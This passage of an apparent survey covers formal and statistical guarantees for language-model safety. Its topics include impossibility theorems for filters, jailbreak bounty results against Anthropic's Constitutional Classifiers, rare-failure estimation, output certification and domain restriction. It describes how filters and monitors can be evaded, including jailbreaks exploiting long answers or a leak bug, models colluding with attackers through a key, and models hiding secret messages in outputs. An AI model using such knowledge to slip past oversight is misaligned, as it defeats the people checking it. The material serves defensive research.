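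The main theorem applies to a model that can produce every finite text, given the right prompt and random numbers. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm can decide the policy, the guard can run that algorithm on each output. For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists, and take any text w. The following procedure decides whether w is forbidden:

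1. Go through all combinations of a prompt and random numbers in a fixed order, running the model on each, until it produces w. This search must end, because the model can produce every text.
2. Give the guard w and the prompt that led to it.
3. Report the guard's verdict.

The first step is necessary because an exact guard only has to be right about outputs that the model can produce for the given prompt. Since w is such an output, the guard's verdict on it is correct. The procedure therefore decides the policy, so an undecidable policy has no exact guard.

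Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. If the guard is sound, all its errors are permitted texts that it blocks.

Many rules are decidable. A program can search a text for banned phrases, or check it against a grammar, as a parser does for masking. Rules about what a program does when it runs can be harder to check. For example, a program might go through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and delete all the user's files if it finds one. To judge this program correctly, a guard would have to determine whether such a number exists, a question mathematicians have studied since 1742.

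No algorithm can answer all questions of this kind, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

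We can take any program, disable all its actions, and follow it with a command that deletes the user's files. The combined program deletes the files if and only if the original program stops. A guard that recognised every file-deleting program would therefore also determine which programs stop, which is impossible.

The argument doesn't depend on deleting files. It works for any policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform, and that forbids some programs and permits others. Mathematicians know this as *Rice's theorem*, after a result published in 1953. Amer and colleagues adapted it from the final results of programs to their actions, since a program can do harm without ever producing a result. (Stopping a harmful action when a running program attempts it is an easier task than predicting it from the text.)

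Rules about truth can be undecidable too. No algorithm can identify all the false statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers, although one can if the statements involve only addition.

### What undecidability leaves open

The theorem applies to models that can produce texts of any length, but real systems have a length limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the set of forbidden outputs is finite, and a table listing them all would be an exact guard. Nobody could write out a table for 10^5,000 texts, but Amer and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that a practical guard for a particular system must be inaccurate or need a lot of computation.

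The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. For any distribution of outputs, some finite list of texts accounts for at least, say, 99.9 per cent of the probability. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on this list never passes a forbidden output, and blocks a permitted one at most 0.1 per cent of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, even an undecidable one, though someone would have to determine which texts on the list are permitted. Restricting the programs can also help. If every program must stop within a number of steps that can be calculated in advance, the guard can run it in isolation and observe what it does.

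A low average error is little comfort when some users are looking for the errors. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per request is at least

α × σ × λ,

where α is the share of requests that come from attackers, σ the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. If attackers send one request in 10,000, succeed a fifth of the time and do at least a million dollars of damage with each success, the expected loss is at least 20 dollars per request. This is true even if the guard almost never fails for anybody else.

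Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules about meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate, a distribution of uses and the kind of attacker they cover. Such a rule is a chance constraint with an attacker added. They also argue that blocking more text is not automatically safer, because a blocked text might contain a warning or remedy that somebody needed.

The mathematics follows from classical theorems and has limited practical importance for chatbots. It applies most directly to systems that write programs. For the rule against helping someone make a bomb, the difficulty arises before the mathematics becomes relevant, because nobody has specified which texts the rule forbids. People often disagree about which ones it should cover, as Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

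### Rules that take too long to check

A guard can also fail because it doesn't have enough time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study two kinds of guard, which they call filters. A *prompt filter* decides whether to pass a prompt to the model, and an *output filter* reads the prompt and the reply. They show that, under certain assumptions from cryptography, there are cases for both kinds where no efficient filter exists.

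For prompt filters, the main assumption is that *time-lock puzzles* exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes at least a certain amount of computation. Cryptographers have proposed constructions, but their security rests on unproven assumptions.

Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. If a filter this fast passes 99 per cent of the harmless prompts, it must also pass about 99 per cent of the harmful ones.

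The result depends on the filter having less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and developers could use it in place of the untrusted model. Developers would also have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Two further results don't require this gap and cover every filter whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, but they assume that the model cooperates with malicious users through a cryptographic key.

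According to the theorem on output filters, for any model there is a second model, about equally fast, and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. As an example of harm that is hard to recognise, Ball and colleagues suggest a business plan that might cut costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of customer. But the definition of harm in the theorem is chosen in the proof together with the second model, rather than taken from everyday use.

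These results refute the claim that a good external filter can make any model safe. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than 60 million dollars by using a seemingly artificial flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the results, but they still don't show that filters fail on any particular model in use, or how often.

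The theorems also assume that the filter can't examine the model's internal calculations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot be achieved from outside the model, which is a reasonable summary if they mean safety for every possible model.

### Guards that learn from examples

Developers can avoid writing an exact definition of acceptable output by training a guard on examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system uses *classifiers*, programs that assign their input to a category, here harmful or harmless.

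The developers start with a *constitution*, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model generates many requests and replies of each kind, and other programs translate and reword them for variety. The developers then train two more language models on these examples. One classifies the user's prompt. The other estimates, after each token of the reply, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the reply is stopped.

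Lowering the threshold catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones. The first prototype's threshold was so low that it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's website Claude.ai. Anthropic offered up to 15,000 dollars to anyone who could get the model guarded by this prototype to answer ten prohibited questions with a single method. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, but nine contained answers to more than six.

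The contest's test also did not fully match its purpose. A language model graded the answers by counting how many expected points they contained. Some of the most successful reports relied on very long answers, many of which Sharma and colleagues considered much less useful than their scores suggested. Another report seemed completely successful because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had detected harm.

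For a second version, aimed at chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. They tested it on attacks built with techniques that the training data had not included:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 14% | 95% |
| Additional refusals in ordinary use | – | 0.38 percentage points |
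| Additional computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals. The increase was larger for chemistry questions, so chemistry students would notice it more than the average suggests. Some attacks were new, and others were designed to get past classifiers. But Sharma and colleagues prepared them in advance, so the test may not show how well the system would resist a patient human attacker who learns from each failure.

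### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past a system that judges the prompt and the reply separately. They replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This was more robust but increased the classifiers' compute by half, so they added a first stage that uses less compute. It screens every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

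In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*. While a language model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe needs very little extra computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

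A single token can produce a high score by chance, so the system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier also processes the conversation, and the final score combines the probe's and classifier's scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they detect more attacks than either does alone. Ball and colleagues' theorems don't cover the probe because it examines the model's internal calculations.

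Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
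| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the evidence that the final version is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The versions also protected different models, and some of the questions and payments changed between tests.

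Nobody found an attack that got the final version to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. But experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found attacks that worked across the questions on the version with two separate stages. Paid attackers' failure to find an attack therefore doesn't show that none exists.

### When unacceptable requests are rare

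A guard's accuracy doesn't reveal how many of its blocks are correct, because that also depends on how common unacceptable requests are. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is unacceptable, and that a guard judges 99 per cent of unacceptable requests and 99 per cent of acceptable ones correctly. Out of 10 million requests:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 99 | 1 | 100 |
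| Acceptable | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

The guard blocks 99 of the 100 unacceptable requests, but it also blocks 99,999 acceptable ones. If the company warned every user whose request the guard blocked, about 999 out of 1,000 warnings would go to people who had done nothing wrong.

In general, the share of blocked requests that are unacceptable is

s × b / ( s × b + f × (1 − b) ),

where b is the share of all requests that are unacceptable, s the share of these that the guard blocks, and f the share of acceptable requests that it blocks. For half of the blocks to be correct in this example, f would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000. A better s would hardly help. Even if the guard caught every unacceptable request, only one more of its blocks would be correct.

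Cunningham and colleagues' final system blocks 0.05 per cent of traffic, or 5,000 requests in 10 million. If 100 of those 10 million were unacceptable (the real number may be quite different), at most 2 per cent of the blocks could be correct. For most services, wrongly refusing one request in 2,000 is tolerable if it protects against a serious danger. If a service had a hundred such rules, each with a separate guard that blocked 0.05 per cent of traffic, the guards together would block up to 5 per cent of requests.

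The same calculation applies to replies. If a system redraws each blocked reply until one passes, as in rejection sampling, a guard that is 99 per cent accurate in both directions only divides the odds of an unacceptable reply by 99. If the model replies unacceptably to a prompt 1 per cent of the time, the rate falls to about one in 10,000. If it does so 99.9 per cent of the time, the odds fall from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so 91 per cent of the replies that pass are still unacceptable. Each redraw is another chance for the guard to pass an unacceptable reply.

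Refusing after the first block is much safer. An unacceptable reply to the second prompt then gets through only about 1 per cent of the time. But the user can send the prompt again, and if the guard's errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one unacceptable reply gets through in 100 attempts.

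## Can a model be checked over every input it may receive?

A developer who can't rule out violations can still measure how often they happen. The simplest case is a single prompt, where the model defines one fixed distribution over texts. The violation probability p is the total probability of all replies that the checker rejects. Summing over 10^5,000 texts is infeasible, so the developer draws n independent replies and counts the violations. The developer can then discard any value of p that would make this count very unlikely.

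### How many clean draws are enough?

The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a method from 1934, turns such a count into a range for p. The developer chooses α, the accepted risk of error, which is 0.01 for 99 per cent confidence. If k violations occur in n draws, the upper end of the range is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer violations is α/2, and the lower end is the value at which the probability of k or more is α/2. At 99 per cent confidence, four violations in 10,000 draws give a range of about 0.7 to 12.6 in 10,000.

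With no violations at all, the upper end solves (1 − p)^n = α/2, so it is

1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

At 99 per cent confidence, 10,000 draws without a violation show that p, the probability of a violation, is at most about 5 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 5.3 million such draws, or 2.65 billion tokens for a single prompt if each reply has 500 tokens. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, because it would lead to about a thousand violations in a billion queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day.

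Safety tests often draw only one reply per prompt. Angell and colleagues sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable token, a judge program rated its reply harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When 10,000 replies were drawn at random for each request, the program rated at least one reply harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

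If false alarms are equally likely on every reply, the judge's own mistakes can explain less than a quarter of the result for Llama. With so many draws, one false alarm in 10,000 acceptable replies would flag 63 per cent of all requests. But the judge flagged only 17.9 per cent of the requests to Olmo, so its false alarm rate can't be much above one in 50,000.

### Looking for violations instead of waiting for them

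*Importance sampling* needs fewer draws because it takes them from a version of the model that misbehaves more often. Angell and colleagues made such versions by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations while it generates. Each harmful reply then counts only for the ratio of its probability under the original model, p(y), to its probability under the unsafe one, q(y). The estimate from n draws is

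(1/n) × Σ p(y) / q(y), summed over the harmful replies.

Suppose the original model replies harmfully once in 10,000 draws and the unsafe version once in five. In 500 draws, the unsafe version produces about 100 harmful replies. Each is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If this ratio is the same for every harmful reply, each counts for 1/2,000. The total is then 0.05, and dividing by 500 draws gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would find no harmful replies 95 per cent of the time. In their experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary draws with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

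The result is an estimate, not a bound. It is correct on average, but if the unsafe version hardly ever produces one kind of harmful reply that the original does produce, a typical run will miss that kind and give too low an estimate.

A search can instead prove a lower bound on the probability of a violation. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree of possible outputs, in which each branch adds a token. They assume that once a text is harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. If the search has found two separate harmful beginnings with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, the violation probability is at least 0.0004, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

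To decide where to look, the program averages the model's activations over 64 harmful replies to the prompt and over 64 harmless ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction. The program then repeatedly extends the partial reply that best combines a high probability with activations pointing in that direction. When the checker rejects a partial reply, the program adds its probability to the bound and stops extending it. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less, but the bound is still valid.

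Nazeri and colleagues asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive, and the checker looked for three chemical names. The budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only about 11 ordinary replies, none of which contained a violation. The 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a violation therefore ran from 0 to 28 per cent, while the search proved that the probability was at least 3 in 100 trillion. For a similar request to Llama 3.2 3B, the interval ran from 0 to 5.2 per cent, and the search proved a probability of at least 4 in 10 million. Each experiment covered several settings and took about an hour on one NVIDIA H100, a processor common in data centres.

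A lower bound on harm can't show that a model is safe. The results for Phi-4 are consistent with a true probability of 3 in 100 trillion or of 20 per cent. A low bound may mean that violations are rare, or only that the search covered the wrong part of the tree. The softmax already ensures that the probability of a violation is above zero, so the bound is informative only when it is high enough to matter. However, the search also returns the violations it finds, which a developer can use for further training. In one experiment, it found an unlikely opening token after which the model gave harmful replies, a pattern that ordinary sampling would almost never reveal.

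### Bounds from both sides

To certify that a prompt is safe, a program also has to determine the total probability of acceptable replies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a program that does this. It sorts the explored part of the tree into acceptable replies, violations and unresolved beginnings. The probability of a violation is at least the total probability of the violations found, and at most that total plus the probability of the unresolved beginnings.

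The worked example in BEAVER is a model that is asked to list files and replies with a command. The checker forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or read the password file. One *forward pass*, a single run of the network, gives the probabilities of the first token, such as 0.60 for `ls`, 0.12 for `rm` and 0.05 for `chmod`. BEAVER then repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved sequence. For example, it extends `ls` to `ls -la` and confirms that this reply, which has probability 0.30, is acceptable.

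After eight forward passes, the acceptable replies have a total probability of 0.58, one violating reply has a probability of 0.09, and the remaining 0.33 is unresolved. The violation probability is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42. If the checker may reject a reply as soon as it begins with `rm` or `chmod`, a probability of 0.17 counts as violating immediately, and the program needs three fewer passes. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that builds the tree one pass at a time can resolve everything above a chosen probability in fewer passes.

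They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights. In one task the model completes computer code, and a checker looks for known security flaws. In another it continues a sentence, and a classifier rates how toxic the text is. A third task tests whether the model reveals email addresses from a leaked collection. Replies were at most 16 tokens long for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the violation probability is above 10 per cent, as safe if it proves that it is at most 10 per cent, and otherwise as open. For 300 prompts per task, the results were:

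| Model | Insecure code (risky / safe / open) | Toxic text (risky / safe / open) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The prompts included instructions designed to provoke violations, so these rates don't describe everyday use. With 32 prompts running at once, each took about two minutes, and all 300 prompts for a task took less than 25 minutes on one H100, or on two for the largest model. Wadhwa and colleagues also ran their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' search on 50 prompts per task for two of the models. With the same budget for each prompt, that search proved fewer prompts risky than Wadhwa and colleagues' method in every case, for example 20 instead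 of 47 for toxic text from Gemma.

"Safe" here still allows one violation in ten replies, and the method can't easily lower that limit much. For Qwen3-4B, about a quarter of the probability was unresolved on average. Exploring replies ten times less likely took five to seven times as many forward passes and still left 15 per cent unresolved for code and 18 per cent for toxic text. An upper bound of one in a million would require resolving almost all of the remaining probability. Replies of 1,000 tokens would be even harder to check, because the number of possible beginnings grows with length.

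The unresolved share depends heavily on how the system draws tokens. The program divides every logit by the *temperature* before the softmax, so temperatures below 1 concentrate the probability on the likeliest tokens. With a temperature of 0.7, k = 20 and p = 0.8, the unresolved share fell to 1 per cent for code and 4 per cent for toxic text. The developer of a chatbot could certify the exact settings in use, but the certificate would no longer apply if someone with a copy of the weights chose different ones.

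Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce too much text to explore in this way. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each prompt and bounded only the answer that follows each one. For one such model, 164 chains contained draft code that passed the checker, but the answer was certified risky in 80 of these cases. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped just before the line where the flaw occurs, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the risk.

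### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

Results for one prompt don't carry over well to others. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A developer can also draw independent prompts from a stated distribution and sample one reply to each. The Clopper–Pearson interval then bounds the average violation probability over that distribution. If 10,000 replies contain no violations, the upper limit on this average is again 5 in 10,000.

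The hard part is specifying the distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. The user describes scenarios as a network of linked items, and the program selects some of the items at random and turns them into prompts. For example, a program for testing driving assistants chooses whether there is a barrier ahead, and a simulator draws the scene. The model must then say whether the car needs to stop.

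Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that process images, with 200 scenes per scenario and 95 per cent confidence. Qwen2-VL correctly answered whether a right turn was possible between 78 and 88 per cent of the time in clear weather, but only between 3 and 10 per cent of the time in heavy rain. The road was always clear in this scenario, so the wrong answers ruled out a turn that was possible, though the paper describes the result as a critical safety failure. The braking test is more worrying. In clear weather, Llava answered correctly only 19 to 30 per cent of the time, less often than a coin toss would. In one scene it answered that the road was clear although a barrier was in front of the car.

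Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER to bound the probability that Qwen3-4B reveals an email address in response to each of 50 prompts, then averaged the bounds. Over ten such tests, the average bounds put the probability between 24 and 48 per cent. Drawing one reply per prompt with the model's default settings gave between 1 and 6 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the settings, so a certificate has to state both which prompts it covers and how the system draws its tokens.

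The resulting guarantee can be strong but cover only a narrow set of inputs. Wadhwa and colleagues tested email privacy with 300 prompts drawn from 10,000 combinations of 50 requests and various adversarial instructions. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42 per cent of the combinations were risky. This result applies to those 10,000 combinations, not to every way somebody might ask for an email address.

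### Estimating and forecasting rare failures

Sampling prompts, like sampling replies, usually misses rare failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They tried to estimate how often random inputs from a precisely specified distribution lead to a particular rare output when the model always picks the most probable token.

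Two methods estimate how often a model would produce a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the output, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the output. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was the more accurate of the two and that both did better than plain sampling.

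*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One of the methods it examines splits each set of activations into two parts, one of which points towards the rare output. The method combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

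Suppose part a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and part b is 1 when a is 0, and 0 otherwise. The two parts are uncorrelated, but they are never both 1. If they were recombined independently, both would be 1 with a probability of one in nine.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict failures that don't appear in a small test. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the probability is tiny, and then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. In their model of the extreme cases, the negative logarithm of this highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

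For instance, suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a probability of e^−10, or one in 22,000, and the worst of 1,000 has e^−5, or one in 150. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is e^−2.5, or 8 per cent, for 10,000 prompts and e^−1.25, or 29 per cent, for 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts and one reply to each would probably have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tested this on two of Anthropic's Claude models, before and after safety training, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which is quick to compute but only approximates the probability of useful instructions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability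 among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method can therefore warn that a small test has missed something, but it is a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

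The forecast relies on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so it can change considerably from one set of prompts to another. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers.

### Prompts that no sample covers

A guarantee weakens when some prompts become more common than they were in testing, by an amount that depends on the increase. Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x in the tested distribution, and let μ be the certified limit on the average violation probability. If no prompt is more than ten times as probable among new users as it is under D, their average violation probability is at most 10μ. The certificate gives no limit for prompts that have probability zero under D.

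Such prompts can appear without bad intent. An agent's prompt includes the files and web pages it has read, so an agent in a new workplace receives prompts that nobody could have sampled in advance. The developer can collect fresh prompts and repeat the test, but the new certificate covers only the conditions under which those prompts were collected.

An attacker doesn't draw prompts from a distribution, but chooses them. For a single prompt x, a limit on the average guarantees only that

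violation probability of x ≤ μ / D(x).

If μ is one in a million, this gives no information about any prompt with a probability below one in a million. Nearly every long prompt is far rarer than that. For example, a 100-token prompt has a probability of 10^−100 if each token has a probability of one in ten.

Suppose one prompt in a billion makes the model break a rule 99 per cent of the time, and no other prompt ever does. The average violation probability is then about one in a billion. A test with 5.3 million random prompts has only a 0.5 per cent chance of including that prompt, so the model will almost certainly pass and be certified as having an average violation probability of at most one in a million. The certificate is correct, but an attacker who finds the prompt will succeed 99 per cent of the time.

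A guarantee against attackers has to limit the highest violation probability over all permitted prompts, not the average. A single bad prompt is enough to show that this maximum is high, but a tester would have to cover every prompt to show that it is low.

### Proofs about the network itself

*Formal verification* can cover many inputs without trying them one by one. Consider a network that classifies a 20-word film review as positive or negative. If each word may be any of five listed synonyms, there are about 95 trillion versions of the review. A verifier replaces each input number with a range wide enough for all the synonyms, then calculates the range of every number in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "positive" is above the highest possible score for "negative", every version is classified as positive.

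The ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose a number x lies between −1 and 1, and a later layer subtracts one copy of x from another. The result is always 0, but a program that treats the two copies as independent gets a range from −2 to 2. This extra width can build up over the layers until the final ranges are too wide to prove anything. Better methods track some of the relationships between values, but this takes more computation.

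Chaudhary and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind as mostly limited to toy properties, such as small changes around one input or replacements from a word list. They argue that verifying the network itself doesn't scale to modern language models, loses too much precision, and requires access to weights that companies keep private. Wadhwa and colleagues add that existing verifiers are built for models with one definite output for each input, and can't handle a model that samples each token at random. BEAVER could scale to 70 billion weights because it fixes the prompt and runs the network normally. Its proofs therefore don't apply if the prompt changes, even by one punctuation mark.

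Even a much better verifier would need a description of the inputs it must cover. Synonym substitutions in a given sentence are easy to describe, but they are a tiny part of what a user can type.

### When the checker is wrong

Every bound in this section applies to what the checker rejects, which may differ from what people find unacceptable. Let v be the true violation probability, s the share of violations that the checker rejects, and f the share of acceptable replies that it rejects by mistake. The probability that it rejects a reply is

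m = s × v + f × (1 − v),

and solving for v gives

v = (m − f) / (s − f).

Sampling gives a bound on m. To turn it into a bound on v, the developer needs s and f, and estimating those requires people to label replies.

As with guards, false alarms dominate when violations are rare. If f is 0.1 per cent and v is one in 100,000, then 10,000 draws contain about ten false alarms and most likely no real violation. A developer could subtract the expected false alarms, but would have to know f very accurately. It is more practical for a person to read the few replies the checker rejects. This also works for the lower bounds from a tree search, because the search lists every violation it counts. In Nazeri and colleagues' explosives experiments, a refusal that mentioned one of the three chemicals would have counted as harmful, but a reader could have removed it from the total.

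Missed violations are harder to correct for because they are hidden among all the replies that pass. If 10,000 draws produce no rejections, m is at most 5 in 10,000 and v is at most m/s. If the checker finds half of all violations, the limit on v is therefore about one in 1,000. But s depends on the kinds of violation a model produces. If a developer trains a model against a checker and then tests it with the same one, most of the remaining violations may be the kind it misses. Then s could be close to zero, and a test with no rejections would be very weak evidence that v is low.

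If the checker gives a score, the developer also has to choose the threshold. In a separate experiment with 318 prompts, when Wadhwa and colleagues raised the toxicity score at which a text counts as a violation from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of prompts certified as risky for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201. Both counts are mathematically valid, but they are based on different definitions of toxic text.

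## What can be guaranteed by limiting the system around the model?

A developer can also guarantee some properties of a system without understanding the model inside it. A separate program controls which replies leave the system or which actions take effect, so the guarantee depends on that program rather than on the model's weights.

### Keeping a chatbot on one topic

A health service might want a chatbot that answers medical questions and nothing else. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, introduced a method for this called VALID. It uses a large model L, which reads the user's prompt x and writes the replies, and a small *guide model* G. The developer trains the guide only on texts about the permitted topic, and the guide never sees the prompt. For each request, a program takes these steps:

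1. It draws a reply y from L. Let N be the number of tokens in the reply.
2. It calculates how probable the reply is under each model, L(y | x) and G(y).
3. It returns the reply if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), where k is a threshold that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise it tries again, and after T failed attempts it declines to answer.

An attempt can return y only if L's probability for y is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The probability that T attempts return y is therefore at most

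T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear in this bound, so the bound holds for every prompt, including those that an attacker chooses.

With k = 2, a reply passes if L's probability per token is at most four times the guide's. Suppose L writes a 20-token reply and gives each token a probability of 0.1. If the reply is on topic, the guide might give each token 0.05, so the ratio is 2 and the reply passes. If it explains how to commit tax fraud, the guide might give each token 0.01, so the ratio is 10 and the program rejects it. A cleverly worded prompt could make L almost certain to write the tax advice, but this would only raise the ratio. The advice can pass only if L's probability for the whole reply is at most 0.04^20, or about 10^−28, in which case L would hardly ever write it.

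Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, using a model with 8 billion weights as L and a guide with 184 million. They collected questions and answers on other topics as examples of forbidden text, then set k so that none of these examples could have a probability above a limit ε. At ε = 10^−5 and with one attempt per request, the program wrongly rejected 15 per cent of medical answers. Stricter limits reduce performance on the benchmark PubMedQA, where a question counts as solved only if L chooses the right answer and the program accepts the full correct answer.

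| Limit on each forbidden text | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

The limit applies to each forbidden text separately. Emde and colleagues suggest ε = 10^−9 for a company that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. That calculation would be right for a single forbidden text, but tax advice can take countless forms, and a billion of them at 10^−9 each could add up to a probability of one. For all forbidden texts of 20 tokens, with k = 2 and one attempt, the bounds add up to about 10^12 times the guide's total probability for those texts. This is useful only if the guide's total is far below one in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by sampling.

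VALID also controls only the topic of a reply, not whether it is harmful. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as advice to take tablets with alcohol and a warning against it. The guide also doesn't take the question into account. "Once a year" is a sensible reply to someone who asks a tax chatbot how often a report is due, but the program might also accept it as the answer to how often to shower. A general assistant is harder to restrict this way because it has no narrow topic. A guide trained on everything people may legitimately ask about would be trained on a lot of chemistry, so it would assign a higher probability to a text on explosives than a guide trained on a narrow topic would.

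### Several models that have to agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare several full-sized models. They address harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. The model that hid the message gives that image a much higher probability than other models do, so comparing the probabilities can reveal that the image contains a hidden message.

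Suppose there are n models, and at least s of them are safe, though nobody knows which. In each round, the program picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then calculates the output's probability under all n models and accepts the output with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all n probabilities).

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it *abstains*, which means that it gives no answer.

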